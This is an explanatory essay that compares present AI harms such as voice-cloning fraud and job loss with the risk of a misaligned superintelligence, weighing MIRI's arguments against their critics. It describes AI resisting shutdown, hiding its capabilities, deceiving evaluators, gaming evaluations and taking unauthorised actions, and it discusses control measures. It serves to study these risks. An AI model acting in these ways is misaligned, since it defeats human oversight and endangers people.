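# Present AI harms and superintelligence risk: which concerns are distinct

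## What the two kinds of concern are and how harms are sorted

Discussions of what could go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI) tend to cover two different kinds of case. In the first, a criminal uses an AI system to copy a young man's voice from a recording, then phones the man's mother with the copied voice to say that he is in jail and needs money. The system does what the criminal asks, and the mother loses her savings because the criminal wanted them. In the second, which is hypothetical, a company builds an AI system far more capable than any person. The system pursues a goal that nobody gave it and does great harm to people who can no longer switch it off, even though everyone at the company may have meant well.

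Voice-cloning fraud is one of the *present harms* of AI, those already occurring through its use. Four are often discussed alongside more distant dangers: fraud, election interference, job loss and misinformation (false or misleading information, which many writers call disinformation when someone spreads it on purpose). The machine in the second case would be a *superintelligence*, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether and when anyone will build one. Its fault in the example is *misalignment*, which means that it pursues goals its developers and users did not want. Some researchers argue that a superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it, and they distinguish this danger from the present harms, which they attribute mostly to what people do with AI.

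Two other terms describe how bad the outcome could be. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm from which humanity might recover. Studies and laws set different thresholds for how large that harm must be.

### The quarrel of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone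 who feared terrorists with AI-designed pathogens could sign it as readily as someone who feared an AI that disobeyed humans.

Critics, including Human Rights Watch, responded that scientists should work on the known risks of AI and stop distracting people with speculative ones. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, objected to hearing about runaway AI from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies building it. Four weeks after the statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that talk of AI destroying humanity serves the technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms that AI already causes. The *distraction claim* is the idea that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. It is an empirical claim, which evidence can support or undermine.

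When the statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, named bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation as urgent risks in their own right. He rejected the idea of choosing between these risks and extinction, saying "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'"

Most of this exchange was about whether future catastrophe or present harms should take priority. But the theft using a cloned voice and the harm from a misaligned machine also have different causes, and that difference bears more directly on how to prevent them. Researchers had been sorting AI risks by cause for some years before the exchange.

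### Misuse, accident and structure

People used to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, which excludes accidents and incompetence. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, repeats the usual definition of an accident risk as a risk from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. A misaligned superintelligence would be an accident under that definition, although the word seems to understate the danger.

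In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structure as a third category of risk alongside misuse and accident. According to GovAI's summary of the essay, they did so because some dangers, such as AI's potential to destabilise nuclear deterrence or conflict in cyberspace, do not fit neatly under either of the first two. Suppose that AI made it much easier for one state to track another's missile submarines. The tracking system works as its designers intended, and the state that owns it may want only to feel safer. The other state now has reason to fear that it could not retaliate after an attack, and so to act early in a crisis. Finding this kind of danger requires looking beyond the individual user and machine to how the technology changes everyone's incentives. It may create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or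 between a system's safety and its performance, and it may make competition look more like a race that only one party can win.

*Structural harm* arises from many people's ordinary decisions about AI, without a malicious user or a system acting against its instructions. Job loss is the obvious candidate among present harms. For example, an occupation can shrink because a thousand firms each have sensible reasons to buy software that works.

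The borders between these categories are unclear. Commenters on an online post titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* argued over where to put negligence. A company that releases a system it had good reason to think unsafe does not intend the harm, so "misuse" is wrong, yet "accident" can sound like an excuse. One commenter placed such cases somewhere between the two. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The labels therefore imply something about blame as well as cause, and readers disagree about what they imply. Real events also mix malice, incompetence and bad incentives, and the labels don't specify how much of each makes a case "mostly" one thing.

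### Where the International AI Safety Report puts each harm

The *International AI Safety Report*, the most widely backed assessment in the field, now uses a similar division. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Governments commissioned the report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also signed the 2023 statement.

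Fraud goes under malicious use, together with scams, blackmail and sexual imagery made without consent. So does influence and manipulation, which is the natural home of election interference. Cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons complete that category. Labour market effects go under systemic risks, which the report defines as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, and the two are easy to confuse.)

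Loss of control falls under malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it. The other heading under malfunctions is reliability, which covers systems that fabricate information, write faulty code or give misleading advice. A chatbot that invents a court case and a machine that no one can shut down share a category because both do something that the people in charge of them did not want. Sharing a category does not imply that they are equally serious, or that a remedy for the first would work on the second.

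This scheme divides misinformation between two categories. A propagandist's fake news story belongs with influence and manipulation, while a false statement that a chatbot produces by itself, and that its user believes, is a reliability failure.

The report is also narrower than its title suggests. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition covered. It is meant to complement other assessments, so the omission does not imply that these harms are minor.

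### What the AI Risk Repository counts

There are now many such schemes, and *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) tries to bring them together. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classifications. McCarron, in *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*, dates the addition of the last nine frameworks to 4 December 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the database, still listed that update as the latest in August 2026.

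For the causal coding, the researchers asked who or what causes the risk in each entry (a human, an AI system, or something else or unclear), whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment, the point at which end users receive the system. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain counts as human, intentional and post-deployment. The researchers could code 1,480 of the entries this way.

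Across the frameworks, humans are the cause in 38% of the coded entries and AI systems in 42%, so neither accounts for a majority. Intentional and unintentional harms each make up 35%, and intent is unclear in the rest. About 62% of entries concern the period after deployment and 13% the period before it. When Slattery and colleagues combined cause, intent and timing, the most common pattern was a human acting deliberately after deployment, at 18%, followed by an AI system causing unintended harm after deployment, at 14%.

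The differences appear when one looks at particular kinds of risk. The figures below are percentages of the entries of each kind.

| Kind of risk | Human cause | AI cause | Other or unclear cause | Intentional | Unintentional | Other or unclear intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 81 | 6 | 13 | 82 | 1 | 17 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 72 | 11 | 17 | 89 | – | 11 |
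| False or misleading information | 4 | 87 | 9 | 9 | 58 | 32 |
| Inequality and decline in employment quality | 46 | 33 | 20 | 35 | 22 | 43 |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 8 | 74 | 18 | 52 | 14 | 34 |

Fraud and disinformation are classified as one would expect. Employment harms have no dominant cause, and the largest group for intent is "unclear". This fits a structural harm, since the frameworks either differ on who causes it or leave the cause unspecified.

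In the last row, more than half of the entries on misaligned AI count as intentional, although they describe outcomes that no human wanted. In this coding, a harm is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal can be the AI system's own. The goal also need not be cruel, so harm caused by an employer who automates to save on wages could count as intentional. The 35% therefore does not measure the share of AI risk that comes from ill will.

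All these numbers count entries in published frameworks. They are not counts of harms, and they carry no information about how likely or how severe a risk is, as Slattery and colleagues say themselves. If forty frameworks list the same risk, it goes in forty times. One reviewer coded each entry, from the wording of the original document, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would code the entries in the same way. (The same initiative has asked experts which of the categories they expect to do most damage, which is a separate exercise.)

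The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview* applies the same categories to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports. About half of these incidents are intentional, compared with 35% of the framework entries, and only 2% arise before deployment. Malicious actors account for more incidents than any other domain. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the great majority of those incidents but just 5% of framework entries, slightly less than the 7% for AI pursuing its own goals. According to the initiative's *Incident timeline*, the share of intentional incidents and the share attributed to humans both rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

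This is some evidence that people cause most of the harm from AI today, but the sample is skewed. Reporting is voluntary, and a language model classifies the incidents. An incident database also favours harms that occur as distinct events. A fake video of a politician has a date and a victim, but when a firm quietly hires fewer junior staff, nobody has an incident to report.

### Two questions about cause

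A simpler test separates the concerns better than any of these codings. It is a working test, not taken from the schemes above, and consists of two questions about a given harm. Would the harm remain if the AI did exactly what its operators wanted? Would it remain if nobody meant harm? The answers combine in four ways.

| | Remains if nobody means harm | Disappears if nobody means harm |
|---|---|---|
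| **Remains if the AI does what its operators want** | Job loss | Fraud with a cloned voice |
| **Disappears if the AI does what its operators want** | A misaligned superintelligence | Excess damage by a criminal's AI agent |

Voice-cloning fraud depends on the thief's intention, without which the mother would not get the call. A perfectly obedient system would not protect her and, if anything, would give the thief a better tool. In the case of a misaligned superintelligence, we assume that nobody at the company wanted the harm, so good intentions do not prevent it. Preventing it requires a system that does what the people at the company wanted.

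Job loss can occur even when the system works properly and nobody intends harm. Software may process invoices as promised, and the manager may bear the clerks no ill will, but the clerks still lose their jobs. Some job losses belong in a different category. A firm might dismiss its staff because it expects a system to do their work, and the system might then fail. If the system had worked, the firm would at least have got what it expected.

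The remaining combination, harm that requires both a person's ill will and an AI's disobedience, is easy to overlook. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human direction. Suppose a criminal sends one to steal files from a company, and it also disables the computers of a hospital he never meant to target. The hospital would have been safe if the agent had obeyed him, or if he had meant no harm and so never launched it. The theft itself is ordinary misuse, so parts of one event can belong in different categories.

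"Operators" here means whoever is directing the system at the time. If a user tricks a chatbot into writing a fraudulent email against its developer's rules, the user is the operator. The chatbot disobeyed the developer but did what the user wanted, so the case belongs with fraud. A system that follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose has not done what its operator "wanted."

The test sorts harms by cause, not by blame or size. The negligent company's case falls in the left-hand column because the company meant no harm, but it may still be thoroughly at fault. The chatbot that invents advice about a medicine, for a user who asked in good faith, belongs in the same box as the misaligned superintelligence, even though the harms differ greatly in size. Superintelligence can also fall in more than one box. An obedient superintelligence used by a tyrant would belong with the voice-cloning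 thief, at a vastly greater scale.

### Three contrasts that are often merged

People who argue about these risks often treat three distinctions as one: whether a harm is present or future, observed or speculative, and caused by humans or by AI. This is easy to do because the standard examples differ in all three ways. Voice-cloning fraud is present, observed and human-caused, while a misaligned superintelligence is future, speculative and AI-caused.

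Other cases do not fit this pattern. Chatbots already fabricate information without any human intending it, which is an observed, present harm on the AI side. By contrast, an attack using biological weapons made with AI's help would be a future harm that a person chose to cause, and the evidence for it is indirect. Bengio and colleagues recount that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

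Present harms are not always well measured. Criminals' use of AI for fraud is well documented, but systematic data on how often it happens and how much money is lost remain limited. Concerns about the future, meanwhile, rest partly on observation. Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, has not happened, and much of the case for expecting it rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. But they also report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. It is speculative to infer from this behaviour that a system will emerge that nobody can bring back under control, and people who accept the observation can still disagree about that inference.

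The Repository's timing code is easy to misread in a similar way. "Post-deployment" means any time after a system's release, so it covers both a fraudulent phone call last week and harm from a superintelligence released decades from now. The label applies to 62% of entries, but that figure does not measure the share that describe present harms.

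## The view that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it

Some researchers think it matters much less who has superintelligence than who has most other dangerous technologies. AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website about AI risk, explains why in a series of answers that includes *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* People can use fire to cook food or burn down a village, and nuclear reactions to make electricity or bombs. But a cooking fire can also spread through a city, and a reactor can melt down, without anyone intending it. The website acknowledges that misuse of AI is a real problem, but adds that an advanced system with goals of its own could cause an accident large enough to threaten civilisation.

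The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the theory behind this view in 2012. Its best-known advocates today are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI helped found the field of AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the case to a general audience. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which they co-wrote, goes through the argument step by step and puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

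### Developers do not choose a system's goals precisely

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions that the computer follows. To make a modern AI system, engineers instead write a learning procedure and run it on large amounts of data. This produces a network that does the job, but no one knows quite how. Geoffrey Hinton compares writing the procedure to designing the principle of evolution. MIRI says developers have "grown" these systems rather than designed them.

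Developers of superintelligence face two problems. They have to choose a goal that would be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the end, which researchers call *outer alignment*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and induces tumours in every living person, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Developers also have to get the chosen goal into the system, which is called *inner alignment*. MIRI considers this the more fundamental problem, since the choice of goal matters only if developers can instil it.

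MIRI's main analogy for inner alignment is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people pass on their genes, yet people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, a craving that was a good guide to nutrition until the invention of junk food. Researchers have seen the same thing on a small scale. They trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to collect keys for their own sake. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

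Testing does not solve this because, like training, it measures only behaviour. A system that shares its developers' aims would get the same score as one that behaves well only because this currently suits some other aim. MIRI argues by analogy that if you gave someone power in a board game while they knew you were watching, you would learn nothing about whether they would abuse great power.

So far, the argument implies only that the system's goals will differ from the intended ones in ways nobody has noticed, not that the system will be hostile.

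### Many goals give the same reasons to seek power

Such a difference would matter less if intelligence brought good values with it. But Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Even if there are moral truths that a fully rational being would act on, a system could lack the ability to recognise them and still plan very well.

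Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These aims include staying in operation and keeping their present goals. The sand-counter would stop counting if somebody switched it off or if its operators gave it a new goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, even if it feels no fear and has no attachment to life.

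The same reasoning applies to resources. In its earlier research agenda, discussed in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI rejected the idea that machines would have a human "lust for power" but observed that more resources help with almost any goal. For example, the sand-counter could use more computers to check its total.

MIRI argues that people would be in the way of a superintelligence's goals. People depend on air, water, sunlight and food, all of which the system could use for something else. They might also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a serious rival. If the first system built enough machinery, the waste heat alone could make the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI argues that the system could harm people without hating them, just as the chess program Stockfish captures its opponent's pieces without hatred.

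The comparison only works if a superintelligence would pursue a target as persistently as Stockfish does. MIRI thinks it would, because long, complicated tasks in a changing world require persistently overcoming obstacles. AI companies want systems that can do this. But a system working this way to get a ball up a hill would treat a person in its path as an obstacle, just as it would a wall.

### A far more capable system could succeed

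Many people with bad goals do little damage because others stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect this to work against a superintelligence. The publisher's description of their book says such systems would crush humanity as easily as modern chess programs beat the world's best players.

MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance at that rate, since experiments take time. But it expects the system to plan each experiment as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms because it could test them quickly.

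On this view, the system would also hide what it can do until it is sure of winning, so people might get no warning. Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to another difference from space flight. An agency that loses a probe can spend a few more years and a few hundred million dollars on another attempt, but if the book is right, nobody would be left to try again after a failure with superintelligence.

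### Why good intentions would not prevent it

None of these steps depends on what the builder wants. Suppose an elected government builds a superintelligence to cure diseases, with its citizens' approval and no intention of using it as a weapon. Its engineers would have the same training methods as everyone else and could not check which goals the system had acquired. The system would also have the same reasons to resist correction. MIRI says the result would be the same "whether it's built by a private company or by a military", and in a democracy or a dictatorship. It argues that a superintelligence would have power over its builder, whereas a bomb remains in its builder's possession.

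People who hold this view treat the risk as separate from fraud or job loss. Even if the police caught every gang that used cloned voices, propagandists gave up, and every worker whose job disappeared found a better one, developers would still be training systems whose goals they could not verify. Solving alignment would not stop criminals from using cloned voices to steal. AISafety.info lists two separate tasks: stopping bad actors from misusing AI, and making it possible to use powerful AI safely at all.

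The website calls job loss a real concern, but says it focuses on extinction because a superintelligence able to outcompete many workers might also be able to kill everyone. This reason is based on severity, but it also attributes both outcomes to the same capability, so job loss is less separate from extinction than fraud is. Job loss still doesn't require misalignment.

### Three meanings of "inherent"

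People sometimes summarise this view by saying the risk is inherent in superintelligence. That can mean any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

The weakest version of this view is that the risk does not depend on anyone's ill will. Bostrom, AISafety.info, and Yudkowsky and Soares all defend it. AISafety.info goes little further. It says only that nobody *currently* knows how to specify safe goals and make advanced systems follow them, and it describes alignment as a problem to solve.

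Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim, that the risk follows from the way developers now train AI. On its website, MIRI predicts extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence soon "via anything remotely resembling current methods". *The Problem* allows that there are probably ways in principle to build AI without these defects, although finding them might take several generations of researchers. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out this qualification, which makes the claim sound broader than it is.

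The strongest claim is that any possible superintelligence would be dangerous. None of these authors says that every superintelligence would be misaligned, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that some could be aligned. If great intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can also go with a goal that is good for people. Bostrom notes that the thesis is about what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a system goals that respect human beings. His 2012 argument was not about any particular training method.

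In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute comes closest to the strongest claim, but with a different argument. He thinks the danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines used it. His main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A well-aligned system might refuse, but others would build systems without such limits or remove the limits from existing ones. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make one openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen adds that alignment work makes AI products more attractive, which speeds up the arrival of these powers.

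Even so, his argument assumes that there will be a cheap technology capable of ending humanity, and that institutions will fail to keep it from people who want to use it. Either assumption might prove false. His cultist also means harm, so by the two questions about cause this is misuse on an enormous scale. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also focus on how people use AI, but they reach much less alarming conclusions.

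Accepting the risk also does not settle whether anyone should build superintelligence. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 445* a paper in which Bostrom argues that superintelligence could be worth pursuing for its health benefits, even at some risk to the species. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since people already die of age and disease. An argument about what causes the danger is therefore not enough to justify a ban.

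### "No reason to build robots with the same drives"

One of the best-known objections comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for years. He said that people do bad things to each other partly because evolution gave them drives such as self-preservation, and that engineers have no reason to build the same drives into robots. He is denying that intelligence alone would make a system avoid shutdown.

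Bostrom had already granted that a machine might place no value on its own survival, but he claimed it would often have a reason to survive anyway, to finish what it was doing. He disliked the term "AI drive" for this reason. Most adults file tax returns because many plans go wrong if they don't, and nobody would say they have a drive to do so. Russell makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*).

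This answer to LeCun seems right to me about the instinct he describes, but his objection has a stronger version. Developers might be able to build a system that works persistently at long tasks without interfering when people try to shut it down. In experiments, some current models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but a commenter at Human Progress points out that the same models comply when the wording or framing changes. He thinks this looks more like role-play than a lasting goal. Another commenter agreed that today's models have no stable drive to preserve themselves, but replied that they don't need one.

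If resistance to shutdown persisted across many wordings and grew as systems got better at long tasks, that would support Bostrom. If developers could train it away and it stayed away in unfamiliar situations, that would support LeCun.

### From a reason to a catastrophe

Thorstad (2026) criticizes instrumental convergence in more detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He thinks the thesis conflates claims of different strength. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his projects, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that does pursue power may want only a modest amount. The extinction argument requires a system that seeks enough power to disempower humanity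 permanently, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't show that a system would do so.

One of those arguments is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of models, most sets of preferences favour keeping options open. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Shutdown comes first in only 6 of the 24 possible rankings of these four outcomes. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on. With 99 other outcomes, shutdown would come first in one ranking out of a hundred. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

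Thorstad replies that counting the possible rankings does not tell us which one a system will have. He gives the example of his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most possible rankings would put a crime first, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Like his upbringing, a system's training does not produce values or goals at random.

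He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. The counting argument implies that most agents would enter it. If they would, Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If a clever agent would instead see that all these states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

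MIRI uses a similar image when it says that most of the "lottery tickets" humanity could draw are losing numbers. I think Thorstad's criticism is a good one against anyone who treats the lottery as the whole argument. But MIRI also claims that training tends to produce proxies for the intended goal, and that these diverge from it as systems become more capable. So the dispute is again about what training does.

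### How badly training could miss

Thorstad accepts that training will get goals somewhat wrong. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't kill anyone. He asks for a reason to expect errors so large that a system would accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of its goals.

Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He says that simple agents may hoard keys, but that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why that would be a mistake.

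This is some evidence against the story of a machine that takes a request too literally. It is weaker evidence against MIRI's view, because MIRI does not expect the catastrophe to come from a badly worded wish and says a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. We can learn from a conversation with GPT-4o whether it understands what people want, but not what it would do if it had real power and nobody could stop it.

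The trouble is finding evidence that would tell us. MIRI says that no amount of testing in artificial settings can show that a superintelligence is safe, because a dangerous one would behave well until it had a real chance to take over. But it also cites bad behaviour in tests as a warning, including an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model secret instructions during training and it kept them secret from its evaluators. If bad results should make us more worried, good results ought to make us at least slightly less worried. That applies particularly to today's systems, which MIRI itself describes as poor at deception. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their reply to the book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"; it is among the critiques listed on 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

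Researchers could help by measuring whether mistaken goals become rarer or just harder to spot as systems grow more capable. They could also try to read a system's goals from its internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour, though MIRI judges that present tools are nowhere near good enough.

### Capabilities that nobody has shown

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* suggests that most people who are calm about superintelligence just don't think anyone can or will build it, and have no settled belief that it would be safe. They are denying that the capable, goal-directed system in the argument will ever exist. Thorstad notes, more cautiously, that it may not be obvious that future systems will behave as though they had goals and were optimising for them.

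Nielsen answers that a long wait would not remove the problem if someone eventually built a superintelligence. MIRI argues that people who find chatbots aimless also tend to notice how bad chatbots are at long projects, and that the two weaknesses are connected. It cited OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned further ahead and persisted more than its predecessors, as an example of change. MIRI would be wrong about the connection if systems came to finish projects lasting months but still dropped a task as soon as anyone asked. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions are also relevant to whether the two are connected.

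The danger may also depend on what happens before superintelligence is built. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven and lists three questions it leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. When *The problem* was posted on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guessed that three years of working with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover about three times less likely.

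MIRI answers that many of the worst problems do not appear in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt that mattered. This answer would look less plausible with each generation of systems if existing safety methods kept working on the next one with few surprises.

### Dependence on people

One objection is that a superintelligence would run on computers that people build, power and repair. If everyone died, the power stations would soon stop, and so would the computers. If this objection is right, the system could not succeed, or at least not by killing people. A related argument from economics is that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one, so the machines would do better to keep us alive.

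Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. MIRI gives the example of horses. After the car arrived, people did not keep trading with horses, and they turned the surplus animals into glue. A system that needed human workers could make itself indispensable while it developed machines to replace them.

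I find the objection strong against sudden extinction. A system that planned well would not destroy the people who kept it running, and building replacements for mines, chip factories and power stations would take time, during which someone might notice. The objection is weaker against loss of control, because a system could get people to do what it needed by paying, persuading or deceiving them. Nielsen doubts that we could "simply turn [AI systems] off", because even Facebook would be hard to shut down when so many people and businesses rely on it.

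How long a superintelligence would depend on people is partly an engineering question. One could measure how much of the work of making chips and electricity still needs human labor, and how fast that share is falling. A factory that could build and repair its own machines from raw materials, with no people on site, would remove much of the protection this dependence provides.

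## The view that the danger lies in people and companies using AI

Many people who study AI think the danger comes from people and organizations rather than from superintelligence. Their examples include criminals who clone voices, governments that watch their citizens, and companies that sell the software to both. They give different reasons for this view, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others. Some say that only these harms have good evidence behind them. Others say that people can keep AI under control much as they control other technologies. A third group objects to talk of machines acting on their own because it draws attention away from the companies that build them.

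### Documented harms and hypothetical ones

Soon after the 2023 statement on extinction, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers replied to it in the magazine Noema with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that researchers have already documented harms such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy, and have proposed remedies for them. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence possible but very unlikely, and conclude that some research on this risk should continue but that it should not rank with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

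They also think people would see the danger coming. A superintelligence could not do without humans until mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories could all run without them. It would also need to gain control of weapons of mass destruction before it could kill with them. Richards and colleagues call such steps checkpoints, at which people could notice the change and intervene.

This argument is useful because anyone can check how far automation has gone, but it gives less warning of a system that gets people to do its work. Richards and colleagues answer that the best defence is to counter the manipulation that scammers already use AI for. Teaching people to distrust suspicious emails does help, whether a person or an AI sent them, but it would help less against a manipulator far better than any scammer.

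AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, takes a similar position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to making superintelligence the sole focus. They mainly criticise longtermism, which they define as the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. On this view, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present harm, because it is multiplied by a nearly endless number of future people. They complain that the 1% is only somebody's judgment, and the same dispute arises over surveys of experts.

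That complaint about the number is fair, but the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. Someone who rejects longtermism would still want to know whether the 1% was roughly right.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the complaint about priorities again in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, quotes him as saying "Obviously we should worry" about the apocalypse, but that a thousand other things he worries about are already going to happen. He wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. His remark about attention is a version of the distraction claim, which researchers have tested separately.

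None of this shows that people's intentions cause the harm. Richards and colleagues' example of AI contributing to mass death is a flawed system in charge of nuclear weapons that does something unexpected. This scenario is more credible than one about superintelligence because it requires much less advanced technology, but the harm is still an accident that could happen even if nobody wanted a war.

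### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal", though not minor, because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of. They argue that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

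They begin with how quickly AI will spread. Inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to use the product and reorganise their work around it are separate steps. In his 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gives the example of factories switching from steam to electricity. Owners at first put electric generators where their steam engines had been, which did not work well. They took about 40 years to learn to move the power to wherever they needed it and to rearrange the whole factory. He expects AI to take decades too, partly because it is still unreliable. His team found that the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

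The essay then separates capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people owe their power mostly to tools, whereas Bostrom and others reason from great intelligence to great power. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but can do vastly more. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Even a system that was brilliant at designing drugs would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

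If an AI system's power comes from outside the system, people can limit that power from outside. *AI as Normal Technology* proposes methods that are mostly familiar to engineers: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs. Narayanan compares future workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the lifting.

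A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so much of the defence has to come later, for instance from email filters. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. On misalignment, they expect companies to try a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones, so a machine that took every order too literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a power station.

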